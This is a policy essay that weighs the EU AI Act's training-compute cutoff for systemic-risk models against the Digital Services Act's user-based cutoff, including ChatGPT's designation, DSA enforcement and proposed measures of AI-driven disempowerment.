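The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers, and could not rule out another 22. Its list runs only to about mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

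The main reason is that training runs keep growing. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. Computing is also getting cheaper. The Commission estimated in 2024 that training a model at the cutoff cost tens of millions of euros. If it cost €30 million, two years of Epoch's 49 percent annual improvement in chip performance per dollar would lower the cost to about €13.5 million, which many more companies can afford.

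Better training methods have the opposite effect on the cutoff, because they make models trained with less compute more capable. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language ability was halving about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Their data end in 2023, and the pace may have changed since. The table combines their central estimate with the fivefold growth in training runs.

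| Years after the cutoff is set | Largest training run, if it starts at the cutoff | Compute needed for the ability that first took 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²³ |

After three years, a company could use less than a twentieth of the compute to train a model as capable as those that first justified the rules, and the presumption would not apply to that model. Meanwhile, the rules would cover models far less capable than the leading ones.

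The Commission would have to raise the cutoff to keep singling out the most advanced models but lower it to keep covering every model with a given ability, so no single update can achieve both aims.

The Act's wording tends to favour raising the cutoff. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains, so the standard rises as those models improve. A study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed reviewing the cutoff regularly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the study recommended raising it to 10²⁶.

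This makes sense if the worst dangers are new ones that appear first in the strongest models, but less sense for a danger that depends on a fixed level of ability. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen does not become safer when a competitor releases a better model. Defences can improve, for example if better AI finds and fixes the software flaws that an older model could exploit, but they will not improve at the same speed for every danger.

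Raising the cutoff tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would not keep the number of covered models down for long either. If training compute grows fivefold a year, training runs become ten times larger in about 17 months. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, about as many as it had found above the current cutoff in mid-2025, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

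Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting the cutoff. An automatic rule tied to the largest training runs would be easy to write, but it would raise the cutoff even as dangerous abilities took less compute to produce. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest using broad tests of ability to adjust the cutoff whenever a model reaches an established level with less compute. This would track ability much better, but it requires tests that officials can trust.

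### Compute as a measure of risk

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as the best measure currently available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Compute rises with a model's ability, a company can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. The alternatives are harder to measure or come later, since a model cannot be tested before it exists and its number of users is not known until its release. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

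The defence works only if compute is a first filter. Heim and Koessler would use it to trigger further scrutiny, and would base the precautions a model needs on what that scrutiny finds. If a harmless model exceeds the cutoff, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the cutoff is a more serious error, because it may never be scrutinised.

Critics have focused on that second error. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that a larger model is not always riskier. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument and work by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, who describe four ways to get around a training cutoff. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an already trained model, or use more compute for inference.

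Inference is the hardest of these for a training cutoff to account for. If developers increase the number of weights and the amount of training text in the same proportion, training compute rises with the square of the model's size. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP therefore has about a tenth of the weights of one trained with 10²⁶, and can try a question about ten times with the compute the larger model uses for one answer. Ansari suggests that an ability which would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and extra attempts help most where somebody can recognise the right answer, as in mathematics and programming.

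Some existing models already seem to fit the description. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the 10²⁵ cutoff because they are small. All three were built to reason at length before answering, and they are much better at mathematics than the original GPT-4, which Epoch puts above the cutoff at 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The cutoff also misses some specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, even though it was trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the cutoff. The revoked American order would have covered ESM3 automatically because it set a lower limit for biological models. Separate limits for different fields would be a simple improvement, but lawmakers would have to guess in advance which fields were dangerous.

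CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to using any single quantity, because the rest of the Act focuses on what an AI system is for and tries not to favour any technology. The best reply to this and the other criticisms is that the Act does not rely only on compute. When the Commission considers designating a model, it can also weigh the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, among other criteria reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. A company whose model is below the cutoff must still notify the Commission if the model matches the most advanced ones.

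These safeguards are weaker than the cutoff. A company knows how much compute it has used, but it has to judge whether its model matches the leading ones, and it has an interest in deciding that it does not. The Commission has to learn about a model before it can designate it. Pistillo and his co-authors, who are fairly sympathetic to cutoffs, conclude that regulators should combine them with tests of ability and monitoring after release. That seems right. The 10²⁵ cutoff works well for identifying large developers, though they would be easy to find anyway, and it gives the Commission early notice of what they are building. It is much less reliable for small models that are unusually capable.

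### Whether anything changes at 10²⁵

Epoch AI's data suggest that models just above 10²⁵ do not behave differently in kind from models just below it, so 10²⁵ does not appear to be a critical value. When companies do not disclose a model's training compute, Epoch estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests. It checked this method on models whose compute was already known.

| Model | Actual training compute | Estimate from test scores |
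|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ |

The first two are below the cutoff, but their scores made them look like models above it. Across all the models in the check, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's method assumes that scores rise smoothly with compute, so it was not designed to find a jump. But if abilities had jumped at 10²⁵, models below the cutoff should have looked clearly weaker than those above it.

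Particular abilities can still appear quite suddenly as models grow. Different abilities may appear at different amounts of compute, and better methods can lower each amount. The switching price between coal and gas also moved, but anyone could recalculate it from published fuel prices. Nobody has a similar formula for the compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

The 10²⁵ FLOP cutoff is therefore administrative, and companies can sometimes stay below it without making their models much worse. For example, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train on 10 percent less text and finish at 0.99 × 10²⁵.

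The cutoff has leverage because of the duties attached to it. Incident reports give the Commission information it would otherwise lack, and the Commission can correct the problems they reveal by demanding changes to a model or withdrawing it. Together, the reports and these powers form a balancing loop. The loop's strength depends on how thoroughly companies test their models and how willing the Commission is to act on the results. Moving the cutoff doesn't change either of these.

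Moving the cutoff changes who has to comply. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, 25 have a numerical estimate of training compute, and only two of those, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10²⁶. Both models on the list from Mistral, a French company, are below that level. Raising the cutoff to 10²⁶ would have excused Mistral from the extra duties for those models without changing how safe they are.

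## What a training cutoff misses, and the EU's 45-million-user rule

Whether the EU sets its training-compute cutoff at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP matters little for gradual disempowerment, because organisations can hand over work and decisions to models trained with well below either amount. People also lose influence long after a model's training has ended, as more organisations use it. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has a cutoff based on use, and places extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

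### A thousand employers and one model

Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula given earlier, this takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's cutoff. An insurer with 90 claims clerks finds that the model can do a third of their work and lays off 30 of them. Its competitors now have higher costs than it does, so they do the same. Other industries follow, until a thousand employers have each replaced 30 clerks.

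Running the model takes two operations per weight for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Suppose each clerk handled 100 cases a day for 220 days a year, and the model processes 100,000 tokens per case.

| Employers | Clerks replaced | Training compute | Inference compute per year | Duties tied to the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10²¹ | None |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | None |
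| 100,000 | 3 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10²⁶ | None |

When a thousand employers use the model, a year of its work takes more compute than its training did. But the cutoff applies only to training compute, which is the same in every row.

Each employer made a fairly small decision, but together the employers took away 30,000 clerks' pay and power to strike. Managers who used to rely on the clerks' judgement now rely on the model. If the employers had bought ten different models from ten companies, each model would have replaced only 3,000 clerks, but the total would have been the same.

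The pressures that drive this process do not depend on larger models. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, while a person takes years to train. Employers must also pay people a minimum wage, keep them safe and contribute to their social security, and few such rules apply to AI.

Lowering the cutoff would not help much, because a model could pass every safety test the AI Act requires and still replace 30,000 clerks. The Commission can consider a smaller model's reach when deciding whether to designate it, and the Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A model used by a thousand employers would fall short of that number, and designating it would only impose the same duties.

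### Compute used after training

Ansari compared the EU's cutoff with the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code for advanced AI, and found that none of them attaches obligations to inference. A model's ability now also depends on how people run it. Developers can give it more time or more attempts, or connect it to tools and a lasting memory. A model that gets an insurance claim wrong in a single answer might get it right with access to the customer's file and a chance to check its work. Developers can also compress some abilities that used to need a data centre into models that run on a personal computer. Training compute therefore doesn't measure how much work a model does, and it misses some of what the model can do.

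Regulating inference is at least technically possible. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control it, and judged that major providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them. Most of these depend on the company's cooperation. None would be adequate against a well-equipped government trying to evade it, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the controls inside it. Monitoring what people ask a model also intrudes on their privacy far more than monitoring a training run.

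The privacy problem might be smaller for a rule aimed at disempowerment. Finding a dangerous request requires examining individual requests, but totals are enough to measure how much work an industry has handed over to AI.

### A cutoff based on users

The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers search engines and online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains that the Act's strictest duties apply only to the largest services because their failures can harm society on a different scale. Lawmakers set the cutoff at 45 million users because that was about a tenth of the EU's population.

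The law also requires the Commission to reset the cutoff to 10 percent of the population, rounded to the nearest million, if the population moves at least 5 percent from its 2020 level, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. That would take a change of about 22 million people, and by late 2025 the increase was only 2.7 million. The cutoff is indexed, as Social Security benefits are, though it changes in large and infrequent steps. It also goes out of date more slowly than a limit on training compute, because better technology does not change how many people make up a tenth of the population.

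Companies count their own users and, every six months, publish their average number of monthly users in the EU over the previous six months. A company may count someone once even if they use both its website and its app, according to Lewis Silkin's *Deadline day is tomorrow for the DSA user reporting requirement*. It may also leave out bots if this requires no extra tracking of users, under the provision reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 77*. The counts are approximate because the law does not require companies to track individuals.

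The Commission then decides whether to designate a service, and it can use other evidence if it doubts the company's figures. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. If a service stays below 45 million users for a full year, the Commission has to end the designation, as it did with the adult site Stripchat in May 2025.

A designated service must assess and reduce the risks it creates, including risks to elections, public security, fundamental rights, children and users' wellbeing. It must also pay for independent audits, publish a record of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

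By the end of August 2026, the European Commission had designated 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The Commission's list includes YouTube with 417 million users, Wikipedia with 151 million and the games platform Roblox with 46.6 million. Roblox would be just as risky for children with 44 million users, so 45 million is a cutoff and not a critical value at which the risk jumps.

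Even a count of users can be disputed. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only hosting the other sellers makes it a platform. The Law Society of Ireland's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* (2025) reports that Zalando claimed 30 million people a month saw the other sellers' goods, while the Commission counted 83 million users. An EU court sided with the Commission in September 2025, more than two years after Zalando's designation.

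### ChatGPT's designation

ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the list on 31 August 2026 (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission classified it as a search engine because it can search the web. The table shows OpenAI's figures for the search feature, from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, The Star's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026) and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

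| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The feature's user count rose from just below the cutoff to more than twice the cutoff between one count and the next. The Commission was still deciding what to do in April 2026, when a spokesman said it had to consider language models case by case. It designated ChatGPT eleven months after the period in which the count passed 45 million, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. By comparison, the Commission designated the Chinese retailer Shein, an ordinary marketplace, only two months after Shein reported 108 million users. A new kind of service can therefore grow a lot before the duties apply, even when its users are counted promptly.

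These figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, since the law also covers systems related to a designated service.

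The designation could still protect some human influence. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources, which affects what people know when they vote and which publishers can find readers. Outside researchers will be able to request data to check the assessment. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. This access to information may matter more than the exact cutoff that triggers it.

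The EU's 45-million-user rule would not help the clerks in the example, because an insurer's claims system is neither a platform nor a search engine, and the clerks it replaces are not its users. Even if the law covered such systems, the model would have only a thousand business customers, far below the threshold.

### What enforcement has achieved

The Commission had issued three fines under the Digital Services Act by early November 2026.

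| Service | Investigation opened | Fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | 24 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |

The largest fine, 550 million euros against AliExpress, was for failing to curb sales of unsafe and counterfeit goods, according to ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026). The Commission has also obtained changes by agreement. It accepted action plans from X and Temu, TikTok and AliExpress made binding commitments, and in November Meta promised simpler ways to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

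The weakest part of the law is that companies assess their own risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, the service's built-in AI chatbot. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make at least 23,000 sexual images of children, and X published them. One of the reports had rated the spread of such material a low risk. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026, after the harm had happened.

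Meta's reports identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk remained largely unchanged across the first four reports. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it. Meta can still contest the finding.

The law is also under political pressure. El Plural's *Bruselas planta cara a EEUU y defenderá ante la Justicia la multa* (2026) reports that the Commission will defend its fine against X in court, despite American support for the company's owner, Elon Musk. The user cutoff has covered services that plainly matter, and the Commission has been willing to punish some of them. But if a company can leave an AI chatbot out of a report on its own risks, it would be even easier to comply in form only with a duty to report on something as vague as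 human influence.

### What a cutoff for human influence could count

Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. Their description of relative disempowerment suggests tracking labour's share of income and the share of economic decisions that AI makes. Counts of users and inference would be easier to collect but are weaker measures of influence.

| Measure | Who could collect it | How to game it | Duty it might trigger |
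|---|---|---|---|
| Users of an AI service | The company, with checks by a regulator | Split the service or define users narrowly | Assess effects on news and elections |
| Inference volume | Cloud companies and data centres | Run models on private or foreign computers | Report how much each industry uses |
| AI's share of a sector's decisions | The sector's regulator | Have staff approve whatever the AI recommends | Keep enough trained people to take the work back |
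| Labour's share of income | National statistics offices | Pay owner-managers in dividends instead of wages, or the reverse | Give the public shares in AI companies |

A user count suits AI that shapes what many people read and believe, but it misses AI that organisations use internally, even if that AI decides who gets a loan.

Inference volume would count the insurer's claims system, but it is a poor guide to how much influence people have lost. If engineers halve the compute needed per case, the total for the thousand employers halves, though 30,000 clerks are still out of work. Generating a short video could take far more compute than refusing someone a mortgage. Cloud companies could report totals by industry, which would at least show where organisations were handing work to AI fastest.

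AI's share of decisions comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues are worried about, but it is hard to tell who really made a decision. A bank could have an employee sign every loan refusal and report that AI decided nothing. A regulator could test this by slipping 100 deliberately wrong recommendations into the employees' work. If the employees correct only 5 of them, the AI is making the decisions.

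Some decisions also matter much more than others. If an insurer let AI settle 10,000 small claims while its managers decided which kinds of claim to cover, the managers would still have most of the influence. A regulator would so need a separate figure for each kind of decision. Requiring companies to keep enough trained staff to take over again, and to prove it with occasional drills, would address the danger that people could not reverse the change later.

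Labour's share of income is the hardest of the four for one company to manipulate, and governments already publish it. But it would barely change in the case of the thousand employers. If the 30,000 clerks earned €30,000 each, their lost pay would total €900 million, about 0.005 percent of the EU's annual output. Like the unemployment rate in the House bill, it also misses people who are still paid but only pass on an AI system's decisions. Since no single company controls it, it could trigger a national policy but not a duty on a particular firm.

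Any of these measures would also need a cutoff. Nobody knows what share of loan decisions AI could make before bankers lost the ability to resume making them, so lawmakers would have to guess at the cutoff, as they did with training compute.

### Human oversight sector by sector

Supporters of compute cutoffs can fairly reply that the cutoffs were never meant to prevent disempowerment. A first filter for dangerous models is worth having even if it does nothing for workers such as clerks. But it would be a mistake to count it as a protection for human influence.

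Rules on human oversight may suit this problem better than any cutoff, because they apply to a use of AI regardless of the model's size or number of users. The AI Act's delayed rules for high-risk uses require that people can effectively oversee AI systems used for tasks such as hiring and credit scoring. Lawmakers can adapt such rules to each sector. They might require a judge to decide every court case, but require a bank to involve people only in refusals and appeals.

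The insurer's case shows how easily such a rule could fail. Its 30 clerks handled 3,000 claims a day, spending almost five minutes on each. One person approving all of the AI's decisions would have less than ten seconds per claim. This might satisfy a rule that a human must review every claim, but the reviewer could do little more than click a button.

| Rule | Reviewers needed | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
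| A person approves every claim | 1 | 29 |
| A person examines one claim in ten for as long as a clerk did | 3 | 27 |
| A person examines every claim for as long as a clerk did | 30 | 0 |

The strictest rule would remove the whole saving, so insurers would lobby hard against it. Having people review one claim in ten is a reasonable compromise if they can reverse decisions and suspend the system. People would keep some expertise and the insurer would have a way to catch errors, but most of the clerks would still lose their jobs. Oversight rules can therefore protect people's say over decisions better than their income from work.

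Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight would last even in this form. They expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and companies that insist on strict oversight to lose out to competitors. A law requiring oversight from every insurer in a country would remove that disadvantage among domestic insurers, but not against foreign ones. Courts and benefit offices don't lose customers to foreign rivals, so governments could probably keep oversight rules there for longer than in business.
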